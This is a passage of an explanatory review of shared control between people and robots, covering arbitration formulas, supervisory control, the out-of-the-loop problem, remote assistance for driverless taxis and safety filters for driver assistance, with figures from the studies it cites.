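where c lies between 0 and 1. If a surgeon's hand moves 10 millimetres along the planned cut and drifts 2 millimetres sideways, and c is 0.1, the tool drifts only 0.2 millimetres. Other fixtures push back on the surgeon's hand, and some keep the tool out of a region altogether, much as a protective override would.

Hagenow and colleagues found virtual fixtures in 14 of the 195 papers in their survey. Several were in surgery, where one system guides the surgeon's needle during stitching. A fixture with the wrong path guides the hand to the wrong place, so some designers derive the path from several human demonstrations and adjust the strength of the guidance according to how much the demonstrations differ. Others let the path shift over time if the guidance proves wrong.

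Designers can also divide the movement so that the person and the robot never control the same part of it. Lin and colleagues' sorting arm divides it by stage, with the person in control first and the robot afterwards. Hagenow and colleagues describe systems that divide it by function. While the person moves a remote arm, the robot may aim the camera, keep the tool aligned, control how hard it presses, or operate a second arm. This division works well if the person's part depends on knowing where to go and the robot's part depends on precision.

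A compromise is to blend each dimension of the movement separately. With one weight for everything, according to Bowman and Zhang (2023), in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, a robot that has nearly reached the object takes over the rotation of the gripper as well as its position. The person may not have started to turn the gripper yet, and may want to grasp the object from the side instead of the top. Bowman and Zhang give each dimension i its own weight:

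aᵢ = Hᵢ + Bᵢ × (Rᵢ − Hᵢ)

Rᵢ is the weight based only on the robot's progress towards the goal, and Hᵢ is the weight based only on the person's. Bᵢ, between 0 and 1, estimates from the person's movement how willing they are to accept help in that dimension. If Rᵢ is 0.9, Hᵢ is 0.3 and Bᵢ is 0.2, the robot gets a weight of 0.42.

Ten volunteers tested the method by moving kitchen utensils from a holder to a bin while a camera tracked their hands. They made 90 runs with separate weights and 90 with a single weight. With separate weights, the robot followed the person's direction more closely and the runs took less time. More runs also succeeded, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Success rates were low with both methods, partly because the researchers had added errors to the robot's target positions. The researchers also specified which object the robot should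 fetch, so the experiment tested arbitration but not goal inference.

Ten volunteers is typical for this field. In Hagenow and colleagues' survey, the median among studies with more than two participants was ten, and 41 of the 195 papers had fewer than two.

### Sharing control with a generalist robot policy

The systems above rely on goals that engineers have listed or paths they have planned. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can supply helpful movements without either. It is a neural network, trained on a wide range of tasks, that produces robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2026) combined a person's commands with those of a VLA called π0.5 without retraining the model.

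At each step, the VLA and the person can each propose an action made up of seven numbers. Six describe how the robot's hand moves and turns, and the software blends these with the usual formula. The seventh controls the gripper, which closes if either the person or the VLA commands it. When the person gives no input, a is 1 and the VLA drives. When the person does give input, one of three rules sets the weight:

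- Takeover sets a to 0, so the person has full control of the hand's motion.
- Equal blending sets a to 0.5.
- The cosine rule sets a = 1 / (1 + e^(−6c)), where c measures how well the two commands agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

At the pillar, the commands are opposite, so the cosine rule gives a ≈ 0.002 and a blend of about −0.995. The wheelchair goes left, as the person wanted, and avoids the collision. Because the rule achieves this by following the person's command almost entirely, it would barely protect someone who steered into the pillar while the robot tried to turn away.

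Zhou and colleagues tested the rules on ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, which moves familiar objects or changes which object the robot must handle. They then tested two of the rules on a real arm, which had to move a marker off a plate, close a drawer and open a cabinet, with 20 attempts at each. The real-arm figures below are averages over the three tasks.

| | VLA alone | Person alone | Equal blending | Cosine rule | Takeover |
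|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 15.0% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 97.4% | 93.2% |
| Average time, simulation | 30.7 s | 46.0 s | 11.1 s | 13.0 s | 13.2 s |
| Steps with human input, simulation | 0% | 100% | 10.8% | 30.0% | 11.7% |
| Success, real arm | 26.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 98.3% | Not tested |
| Steps with human input, real arm | 0% | 100% | 56.4% | 62.4% | Not tested |

The VLA could still grasp and carry objects when the scene changed, but it often chose the wrong object or seemed to reach for where the object had been in training. The operator could correct this with a few pushes. In simulation, sharing control was much faster than when the operator drove the robot alone, because the operator had trouble judging depth on the screen. On the real arm, where the operator could see the workspace directly, sharing control was faster only for the marker.

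The paper claims that the method improves success over the VLA alone "by up to 82%". This figure matches the simulated tasks, where success rose from 15.0% to 97.4%, or about 82 percentage points. The paper makes the same claim for real hardware, but the average gain there was about 72 points, and gains on single tasks ranged from 50 to 95. In both settings, the person succeeded slightly more often driving alone than with the method, so the method's benefit over manual control was less effort and sometimes less time.

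The gain was smaller where the VLA already worked well. In CALVIN, a simulated kitchen benchmark, the VLA alone completed 63% of the five-subtask chains. With the cosine rule it completed 77%, and the person gave input in 14% of steps.

One operator ran the CALVIN tests and another ran everything else, so the results don't measure how much performance varies between people. In simulation, the operator used a gamepad for the cosine rule and a keyboard for the other two rules, which may explain part of the difference between them. π0.5 has a successor, π0.7, which a person can coach verbally, so the success rates of the VLA alone may be out of date.

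### Does the person still lead?

In the LIBERO-PRO tests with equal blending, the person touched the controls in only about a tenth of the steps. The robot gave most of the commands and the person occasionally corrected it, which is closer to supervisory than assistive mode. On the real arm, the person was active for more than half of the steps, so there is a stronger case that the person was leading.

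Someone who pushes the joystick constantly may still lead very little. If the person's and robot's commands are opposite and equally strong, the blended movement follows the person only while a, the robot's share of the blend, is below 0.5. Above 0.5, the person may still set the goal, but only if the robot has inferred it correctly.

*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) works out which movements a person can produce with the kind of assistance that Javdani and colleagues designed. In its simplified model, the robot moves through open space, and the person influences it only by changing the probability it assigns to each goal. If the robot is outside the area between the goals, it moves towards that area whatever the person does. For example, if a mug and a bowl are in front of the gripper and there is no goal behind it, the person can't make the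 gripper back away. Inside the area, the person can steer the robot anywhere, but only indirectly. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through the cruise control, and suggest that it may explain why users remained dissatisfied with a system that made them faster.

They also found that the software can become too confident about the person's goal. In the earlier example, each push towards the mug multiplied the odds by four. Ten pushes make the mug a million times as likely as the bowl, and a person who then changes their mind needs ten equally clear pushes towards the bowl to bring the odds back to even. Javdani and colleagues' model assumes that people don't change their goals, although real people do. Aronson and Short propose reducing the weight of old evidence by multiplying the logarithm of the old odds by a number below 1 before each update. With a multiplier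 of 0.8, the odds in this example never exceed about 1,000 to 1, and four pushes towards the bowl are enough to reverse them.

They did not test the remedy on users, and their limits on movement don't apply to blending when a is below 1, where part of the person's own command always reaches the motors. Their approach is still useful for other systems because it doesn't assume that people behave as the software expects. In an earlier study, Aronson and Short found that users explore how an assistive system behaves and change their inputs to get what they want. Javdani and colleagues' software, by contrast, interprets each input as if the person didn't know about the assistance.

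### Why some users want less help

Collier and colleagues measured how assistance affects the sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions cause what happens. Their 24 participants used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can. The robot's weight in setting the arm's direction was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and participants didn't know which. The arm moved only while they pushed the joystick, and they controlled its speed. Afterwards they rated statements, including one that the arm had moved as if it were "obeying my will".

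As the robot's input got more weight, the gripper took shorter paths but the participants felt less in control. The software already knew the target, so wrong guesses about the goal can't explain the drop. Collier and colleagues suggest that people compare the movement they asked for with the movement they see. Ratings tended to fall as the angle between the two movements widened. A robot could measure this angle during a task and reduce its help when the angle became too wide.

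Ratings were higher on trials with longer, less direct paths (a correlation of 0.52), which the researchers describe as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. But the robot's weight affected both the ratings and the paths, so the correlation doesn't show that feeling in control makes people less efficient. In some trials with a high weight, participants took a nearly direct path and still gave ratings above neutral.

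Participants then set the weight themselves with a dial while grasping a bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54% of the 192 trials, near 1 in 20% and at 0 in 5%. These settings are weak evidence that people prefer an even split, because the dial started at 0.5 in every trial and participants did not adjust it in two-thirds of them. The researchers suspect that adjusting a dial while steering was too much work. They also warn against applying the results directly to people with disabilities, who may experience agency differently.

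Collier and colleagues review earlier studies of disabled users that had broadly similar results. In one, people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks, either driving it manually or letting it work alone. The autonomous arm took much less effort, but the manual group was more satisfied on average at the end. In another, people with mobility impairments tried several versions of a feeding robot and tended to prefer those that took more effort but gave them more control. In a third, participants could adjust the arbitration rule themselves, and they chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it.

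Collier and colleagues cite studies of other kinds of automation in which people's sense of agency increased with more help. People's preferences also seem to depend on the task and on how accurately the robot predicts what they want. So a designer can't assume that users will like a system just because it makes them faster, or that they will always want less help.

### Which tasks suit assistance

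Assistance suits tasks in which only the person knows the goal but has difficulty carrying it out with their hands or the available controls. Someone who is paralysed may know which piece of food they want next but have only a few weak muscle signals to steer a fork. Hagenow and colleagues note that such signals are usually too coarse to complete a task without the robot's help. Assistance can also suit surgery, where the surgeon decides where to stitch and the robot can steady the needle.

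When the goal is clear in advance, as in sorting blocks by colour, the person has less reason to steer and could supervise instead if the robot is reliable enough. When the movement is easy for the person, help may save little time. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, shared control was no faster than manual control for closing a drawer or opening a cabinet.

The form of help should also match the task. A virtual fixture suits a path that engineers can plan beforehand, and goal inference suits a small set of known objects. When there are several good ways around an obstacle, the robot should choose a route that agrees with the person's or leave the steering to the person, because the average of two safe routes may not be safe.

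## When can the robot lead under a person's supervision?

A robot can lead under supervision if it can usually carry out the movements by itself, and if its mistakes either develop slowly or end in a safe stop, so that a person has time to correct them. The person still sets the goal and can overrule the robot, but the robot controls the motion. This frees the person's hands and may let them supervise several robots at once. However, they spend much of the job watching, and people are poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails.

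### The supervisor's cycle

Sheridan (1992), in *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control*, divides the supervisor's work into five steps. Suppose a guard is in charge of a wheeled robot that patrols a warehouse at night:

1. Plan: the guard decides that the robot should look for leaks, starting with the chemical store.
2. Instruct: the guard marks the aisles on a map and sets a rule for blocked aisles, such as waiting for a minute and then calling for help.
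3. Monitor: the robot drives, while the guard checks its position, its camera picture and any alarms.
4. Intervene: the robot stops at a fallen pallet, and the guard sends it down another aisle or takes the joystick and drives it past.
5. Learn: the guard notices that pallets often fall in that aisle and changes the next night's route.

The robot meanwhile runs its own, much faster control loop, sensing obstacles and adjusting its wheels many times a second. Because this loop runs on board, a signal delay does much less harm than in manual driving.

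An instruction can leave the robot a lot of discretion. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, describe a system in which a person places icons on a map to mark a destination, a preferred direction or a place to avoid. The software combines the icons into one suggested direction, which counts as one vote out of eight. The other seven come from the sonar sensors that point closest to that direction. A sensor's reading counts against its direction if an obstacle is within 40 inches, and in favour if the way is clear for more than 65 inches. A final check rejects the winning direction if it would soon take the robot out of the space the sonar shows to be clear.

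The same program also works with a joystick. Only the source of the first vote changes, from the map to the joystick, so the code for assisting a driver can differ very little from the code for obeying a supervisor.

### The Idaho experiments

Bruemmer and colleagues ran three experiments with the Idaho robots. Two compared how well people did when the robot drove ("shared mode") and when they drove themselves with collision protection ("safe mode").

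For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 107 visitors to a science exposition, none of whom had driven a robot remotely before. Their ages ranged from 3 to 78, with a mean of 14. They got no practice, and each had 60 seconds to find five objects in an arena divided by office partitions: two mannequins, a stuffed dog, a disabled robot and a small fake bomb. On average, they found 2.87 objects when the robot drove and 2.35 when they drove it themselves, a statistically significant difference of about 22%.

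The experiment measured only the number of objects found, so it could not show why the robot's driving helped. Participants may have misread the camera picture. As a robot approaches a doorway, the door frame leaves the picture well before the robot reaches it. The operator sees the next room and assumes the robot is through, but the robot stops to avoid hitting the frame and will not go further.

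The second experiment tested a remedy for this. All 64 participants, mostly high-school students, drove in safe mode and had three minutes to map as much of a maze as they could. Half had live video, and the other half instead had a three-dimensional map that the robot built from its laser readings as it went. The two groups explored about the same amount, but those with the map made fewer joystick movements (1,058 against 1,229) and less often pushed towards an obstacle that the robot had already detected (11.0 times against 14.3). The interface with the map needed 64,000 bits per second, while the video alone needed 3 million.

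This experiment suggests that people understand a robot's behaviour better when they can see what its sensors detect, although it did not compare driving modes. A supervisor who sees only the camera picture may intervene when the robot is behaving correctly.

The third experiment again tested who should drive, this time with less work for each person. Twenty teams of six, mostly school students, had to find three mannequins in the same maze. In each team, two people worked the camera, two drove using the new three-dimensional map, and two navigated with a printed map that marked the mannequins.

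| | Robot drove | People drove with collision protection |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: objects found in 60 seconds | 2.87 | 2.35 |
| Experiment 3: average time to find three mannequins | 466.8 s | 641.1 s |
| Experiment 3: average navigation errors | 16.8 | 25.1 |

The teams took 27% less time when the robot drove. They also made a third fewer errors, mostly because they finished sooner. They made about 2.2 errors per minute when the robot drove and 2.3 when they drove. The researchers counted an error whenever the joystick vibrated because someone had pushed it in a blocked direction.

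Some drivers came to trust the robot more than their own teammates. When told to turn, they sometimes refused because they thought the robot should choose the path. Others took the controls from the robot or ignored the navigators. The researchers noted these incidents informally and did not measure whether the drivers' choices helped.

The experiments give fair evidence that a robot with ordinary obstacle avoidance can drive better than a beginner in a small indoor maze. The participants had no practice, so the results may not hold for trained operators. The robots date from 2005, and both navigation software and displays for human drivers have improved since. Nothing in the arena moved apart from the robot, and a wrong turn only wasted time. As Bruemmer and colleagues point out, the first experiment was too short for participants to get bored. Even the third lasted only minutes, while a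 real supervisor may have to pay attention for a whole shift.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

If a robot can work alone for a while, its supervisor can attend to another one. Crandall and Goodrich use a "neglect curve" to plot how well a robot performs against how long the person has left it alone. A manually driven robot performs well at first but fails almost as soon as the person stops attending to it. A fully autonomous robot performs equally well however long it is left alone, but not as well as it could with a good human driver. A robot that follows waypoints falls between the two, performing well until it runs out of instructions or meets something they didn't cover.

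They compare neglect to a signal delay that the person chooses. When a supervisor turns from robot A to robot B, robot A has to manage without new commands, just as it would if the signal were late. So methods for long delays also suit robots that people leave alone for long periods. They also suggest, as a rule of thumb they did not test, that the more autonomous a robot is, the narrower the range of tasks it can handle.

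Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the same idea to estimate how many robots one person can manage, a number they call fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. If each robot can run for 300 seconds unattended and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can supervise 300 / 30 + 1 = 11 robots, a number called the fan-out. While the person helps one robot, the other ten keep working. Helping those ten takes 300 seconds, after which the first robot needs help again.

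Eleven is an upper bound because it assumes that the robots need help in perfect rotation. Two may get stuck at the same moment, and one then has to wait. If the running times and help times vary randomly around the same averages (exponentially, as in the standard model of such queues), each of the 11 robots waits about 64 seconds on average each time it needs help, even though the person is idle 16% of the time. With six robots, the average wait falls to about 19 seconds. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a robot does while it waits, since a floor cleaner can stand still but a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard.

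The formula also leaves out the time a person needs to catch up on a robot they haven't been watching. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added several kinds of waiting to a simulation of one operator with many drones. The predicted number of drones the operator could control fell by up to 67%, and most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation.

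Requests can also come all at once. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent so many requests to confirm what they had detected that the remote staff fell behind, and some cars held up traffic while they waited. An average neglect time is little help in planning for such events, because the whole fleet can need attention at the same time.

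### The out-of-the-loop problem

A supervisor who has been watching a machine is often worse at taking over than someone who has been doing the work. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It can weaken the supervisor's attention, awareness of the situation, and eventually skill.

*The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948) describes a classic experiment on attention in which people watched a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half-hour.

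Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested a task closer to supervision in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. They caught far fewer when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it switched between high and low every ten minutes, and this difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants had nothing else to do, they caught the failures well in either case. In this experiment, participants missed malfunctions because they trusted a steady system while attending to other work, so the problem may be worse for a supervisor with several jobs than for one who only watches.

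**Awareness.** In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with advice from an expert system, and varied how much the system decided by itself. When the system failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions, and they had understood the situation less well before the failure. Endsley and Kiris attribute this mainly to people passively receiving an answer instead of actively working through the problem. If they are right, giving the supervisor a better display will solve only part of the problem.

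In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks. This suggests that a robot supervisor's training should include working out what has gone wrong as well as practising with the joystick.

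### How strong is the evidence?

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance when the automation worked and tended to reduce workload, but it worsened performance when the automation failed and reduced people's awareness of the situation. The harm seemed most likely once the machine chose actions as well as analysing information. A supervised robot is well past that point, since it chooses nearly all its own movements.

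Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) dispute how far this trade-off applies outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they studied professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulation and did not find the pattern that the meta-analysis predicts. Many of the earlier experiments used simple tasks and participants with little training, while professionals have experience, procedures and colleagues to help them. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same year that the plant study did not properly test what happens when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning's objection does limit what anyone can conclude from student volunteers, but one study that finds no effect is weak evidence that the trade-off doesn't affect professionals.

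Newer studies have followed people in their ordinary surroundings. In *Disengagement from Driving when Using Automation during a 4-Week Field Trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) recorded drivers who used a car's lane-centring system for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as when they first received the car. Only ten of the 20 participants had a car with lane centring, but the result matters because a one-hour experiment would miss inattention that grows as people become used to the system.

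Recent evidence also suggests that experienced professionals can lose skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The doctors steered the instrument themselves throughout, so if the software did cause the decline, people can lose a skill of perception even while they keep manual control.

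Together, the studies are good evidence that a supervisor's attention is unreliable, though they give no single figure for how unreliable it is. A designer can have the robot call when it needs help, so that the person doesn't have to watch at all. Driverless taxi companies mostly work this way.

### Remote advice and remote driving

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run driverless cars and trucks how they use remote staff. In its reply, Aurora (2026) compared its remote specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The specialists can explain an unusual road closure, but the truck drives itself and acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

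According to Motional's letter, a car that meets unfamiliar traffic controls at a pick-up point stops safely and sends the remote agent a picture of the scene with a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to get around a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if nothing is in the way. A Waymo car may keep driving while it waits for the agent's reply, and it usually resolves the problem itself before the reply arrives.

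This arrangement is remote advice. In remote driving, the person gives the moment-to-moment commands, as in manual mode. Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff cannot drive the vehicles. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, when a car is in a bad position and nothing else has worked. A remote operator can take over only at 2 mph or less and cannot drive faster than 10 mph, though elsewhere in the same letter Tesla says the car has to be stationary first. Remote driving lets the car get out of the way without waiting for someone to come and move it.

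Waymo is close to the border between the two. Its specially trained agents can use a tool to move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it off a fast road. Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving and told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | What the company disclosed about staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Sites in Texas and Pennsylvania, 12-hour shifts |
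| May Mobility | No | A "relatively small number" of agents in Michigan |
| Motional | No | One centre in Las Vegas |
| Nuro | No | Centres in the United States |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Centres in Austin and Palo Alto |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | About 70 agents on duty at a time, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
| Zoox | No | Several centres in the United States |

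A robot has more authority under remote advice than under ordinary supervision. The guard in the warehouse can overrule the robot by stopping it or taking the joystick, whereas a car may reject a remote adviser's advice. The passenger sets the destination, but the car gives the commands and prevails in most disagreements with the adviser. Being able to reject advice lets the car protect the passenger when the adviser has misunderstood the scene or is looking at an old picture. However, it also means that the adviser can't be relied on to correct the car's mistakes.

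### How much help do driverless taxis need?

None of the seven companies would say how often their vehicles receive help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report reasonably argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, but without the figures, neither the report nor the companies can show whether help is frequent or rare.

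Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars per agent, although the whole fleet is never on the road at once. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet Handlers* later gave the fleet as more than 3,800, but it wrongly describes the 70 agents as Waymo's entire remote staff rather than the number on duty at one time.

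Waymo's figures set a rough limit on how much help the cars could be getting. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, so each hour of an agent's time covers about 340 miles and 34 rides. Waymo says only that an exchange typically lasts seconds. Assuming 30 seconds per answer, an agent working without pause could give 120 answers an hour, or about 3.5 per ride. The true number must be lower, because agents take breaks and have other duties, such as checking whether a car is clean. The figures rule out a person continuously driving each car, but they don't show whether a car needs advice on every ride or once a week.

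Waymo argues in its letter that the number of requests would mean little, because the car resolves the "vast majority" before an agent replies. That is a good reason to publish the number of answers as well, but Waymo treats both numbers as trade secrets. It reports that requests per mile have fallen "materially", without giving a figure. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. The cars have evidently improved at getting around obstacles, but the total number of remote interactions could have risen or fallen.

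The letters give more detail about fatigue. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Tesla's operators have two 15-minute breaks and a lunch break in a shift with 7.5 hours of active work, and software checks whether they are paying attention. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts. These agents mostly answer requests, so Mackworth's half-hour limit doesn't apply to them directly. Their difficulty is more like that of the drone operators, because each request requires them to understand, within seconds, a scene they were not following.

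### When the car doesn't ask, or the advice is wrong

A system that relies on the robot to call for help only works if the robot recognises when it needs help. As with the novelty scores, a car can misread a scene without any sign of doubt. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan describes a Waymo that tried to drive past a police car as it zigzagged across a Californian freeway with its lights on to hold back the traffic. Hogan was confused by his own first such road block, but still knew to slow down and stay behind. After this and other incidents, California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo issued a recall to correct how they handle closed lanes and junctions where a person directs the traffic. Hogan doesn't report whether the car asked for advice, but if it didn't, no adviser would have been watching.

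In an example of the opposite failure, a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, according to a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation cited by Markey's office. Yet all seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

Both claims can be true of the same car. Before it follows a suggested path, the car can check for a cyclist or a wall, because its sensors detect them directly. But when it requests help because it can't identify something, it can't check the answer in the same way. Letting the car reject advice therefore protects people better against collisions than against mistakes about what a sign or signal means.

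Markey's office suggests that a slow connection or unfamiliarity with American road rules may have contributed to the school-bus case, since about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. The office offers no evidence for either explanation and does not know where the agent was. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. The extra tenth of a second could matter a lot to someone steering a car remotely, but it is less likely to change an agent's answer to a question about a stationary bus.

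The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has asked the US road-safety regulator to investigate remote assistance, and Markey plans legislation that would limit delay, set qualifications for remote staff and require reporting. A requirement to report how often remote staff help and how often their advice is wrong would fill the largest gap in the evidence.

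## When should the robot be able to overrule the person?

A driverless taxi overrules a person when it rejects a remote adviser's dangerous suggestion, but the adviser isn't driving. Overruling someone whose hands are on the controls is harder to justify. There is a good case for it when the robot can detect a danger or react to it better than the person can, and when the drawbacks of a needless correction are small compared with the harm it could prevent. The correction itself also has to be safe, and designers have sometimes got this badly wrong.

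### Guarded motion

The simplest protective override is a speed limit that tightens as the robot gets closer to an obstacle. Engineers call it guarded motion. A robot that brakes at a constant rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop from speed v. If the obstacle is d metres away and the robot should stop a distance d₀ short of it, the highest safe speed is

v = √(2 · a · (d − d₀))

Suppose the robot brakes at 1 m/s² and must stop 0.05 metres from an obstacle. When the obstacle is 0.55 metres away, the robot's speed limit is √(2 × 1 × 0.5) = 1 m/s. The limit falls to 0.71 m/s at 0.30 metres, 0.32 m/s at 0.10 metres, and zero at 0.05 metres. The software changes the operator's joystick command only if it exceeds the limit.

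The Idaho robots' safe mode worked on this principle. According to Bruemmer and colleagues, the software reduced the speed in many small steps, so the robot stopped at the same distance from an obstacle whatever speed the operator had set. If the robot was passing an obstacle rather than heading straight for it, the software might slow the robot but would not stop it. The screen marked blocked directions with red ovals beside a picture of the wheels, so operators could see why the robot had overridden them.

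The formula assumes that the brakes act at once and that the obstacle stays still. If the robot takes 0.2 seconds to start braking, the limit in the example falls from 1 m/s to 0.82 m/s. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the limit falls to 0.29 m/s even with instant brakes, because the person covers most of the distance between them while the robot is stopping. The person can also walk into the robot after it has stopped, which no speed limit can prevent.

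### From stopping distance to safety filters

Stopping is not always possible or safe. A racing car that enters a bend too fast will leave the track even under full braking, and an aeroplane can't stop in the air. A safety filter extends guarded motion to such machines. It checks each command before it reaches the motors and changes any that would leave the machine unable to avoid harm.

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) sets out the mathematics for a racing car. The safety margin is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest car, whichever is smaller. A negative margin means that the car has left the track or hit something. The filter uses a value V, the smallest margin that the car would have from now on if it drove as safely as possible. The car can still stay safe if V is zero or more, but a negative V means that a failure is already unavoidable, even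 if the car hasn't reached the edge yet.

For the small robot above, the safest action is to brake fully, so V is the distance that would be left over after the robot stopped:

V = (d − d₀) − v²/2a

At 1 m/s and 0.55 metres from the obstacle, V is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The speed limit in guarded motion is therefore the speed at which V reaches zero.

A last-resort filter, as Oh and colleagues call it, leaves the person's command unchanged until V reaches zero. It then switches to the safest action available to it, whatever the person is doing. This gives the person the most freedom, but the switch can be abrupt.

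The alternative is to correct the person earlier and more gently. At every step, the software chooses the command closest to the person's that satisfies a barrier condition:

Q(x, u) ≥ γ · V(x)

Here x is the current state of the machine, u is a possible command, and Q is the value V would have after that command. The number γ is between 0 and 1 and limits how fast the machine may use up its margin. If γ is 0.9, each step has to leave at least 90% of the current V. The margin can shrink towards zero but never go below it.

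Suppose the small robot is 1.05 metres from the obstacle, moving at 1 m/s, and the filter updates ten times a second with γ = 0.9. V is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 metres, so after the next step it must be at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 metres. If the operator holds the speed at 1 m/s, V will fall to 0.40 metres. The filter therefore applies the gentlest braking that meets the condition, about 0.49 m/s². A last-resort filter would do nothing for the next half-metre and then brake at the full 1 m/s², about twice as hard as the gradual filter does at first.

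Both filters need V, which is easy to calculate for a robot moving in a straight line but not for a racing car. Oh and colleagues described the car's situation with 133 numbers, far too many for an exact solution. They trained a neural network to approximate V by trial and error in a driving simulator for more than three weeks, deliberately starting many attempts in dangerous situations. With an approximate V, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds unless someone verifies the network separately, which they did not do. They also found that searching all possible commands with the network alone gave unsatisfactory safety. Their filter instead searches only along a line between the driver's command and the safest known action, so it may miss a safe command closer to the driver's.

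### A test with 83 drivers

Oh and colleagues tested the gradual filter on 83 people in a realistic racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in one of three conditions, and another five minutes without help. In the ten-minute session, 29 people had the gradual filter, 29 had a last-resort filter and 25 had no filter. The researchers told everyone only that they might receive help from an AI system, so that expecting help would affect all three groups alike.

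Drivers with the gradual filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than drivers with no filter. The difference came mainly from drivers staying on the track more often, since the reduction in collisions was not statistically significant. The gradual filter also did slightly better than the last-resort filter, but that difference was not significant either. The researchers did not train the network against a hostile opponent, because a filter that guarded against every possible swerve by the other car would have made overtaking impossible.

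The gradual filter intervened for more of the session than the last-resort filter (30.3% against 19.7%), but it changed the driver's input less (0.184 against 0.305 on average, where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1). Drivers with the gradual filter felt more in control and rated the driving as smoother than those with the last-resort filter. They were also more satisfied than both those drivers and the unassisted ones. Unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, though not significantly higher than drivers with the gradual filter.

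The paper concludes that its filter improves safety "without compromising human agency or comfort" compared with no filter. This slightly overstates the result, because a modest loss of agency could go undetected with fewer than 30 people in each group. The simulator also didn't move, so "comfort" here means how smooth the drive seemed on a screen.

The comparison is convincing for these two filters but doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The gradual filter acted earlier, but it also took the driver's command into account, while the last-resort filter ignored it. The last-resort filter's emergency driving also came from a network that wasn't trained to drive smoothly. A last-resort filter with gentler corrections might have annoyed people less.

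Drivers may also have come to rely on the filters. In the final session, without help, average lap times got worse in both filter groups but kept improving in the unassisted group. The differences were not significant, and ten minutes is a short time to form a habit.

### How sure should the robot be?

The filters above treat danger as something the software can calculate, but in practice a robot's sensors give it only a probability of danger. The designer has to decide how high that probability should be before the robot overrules the person.

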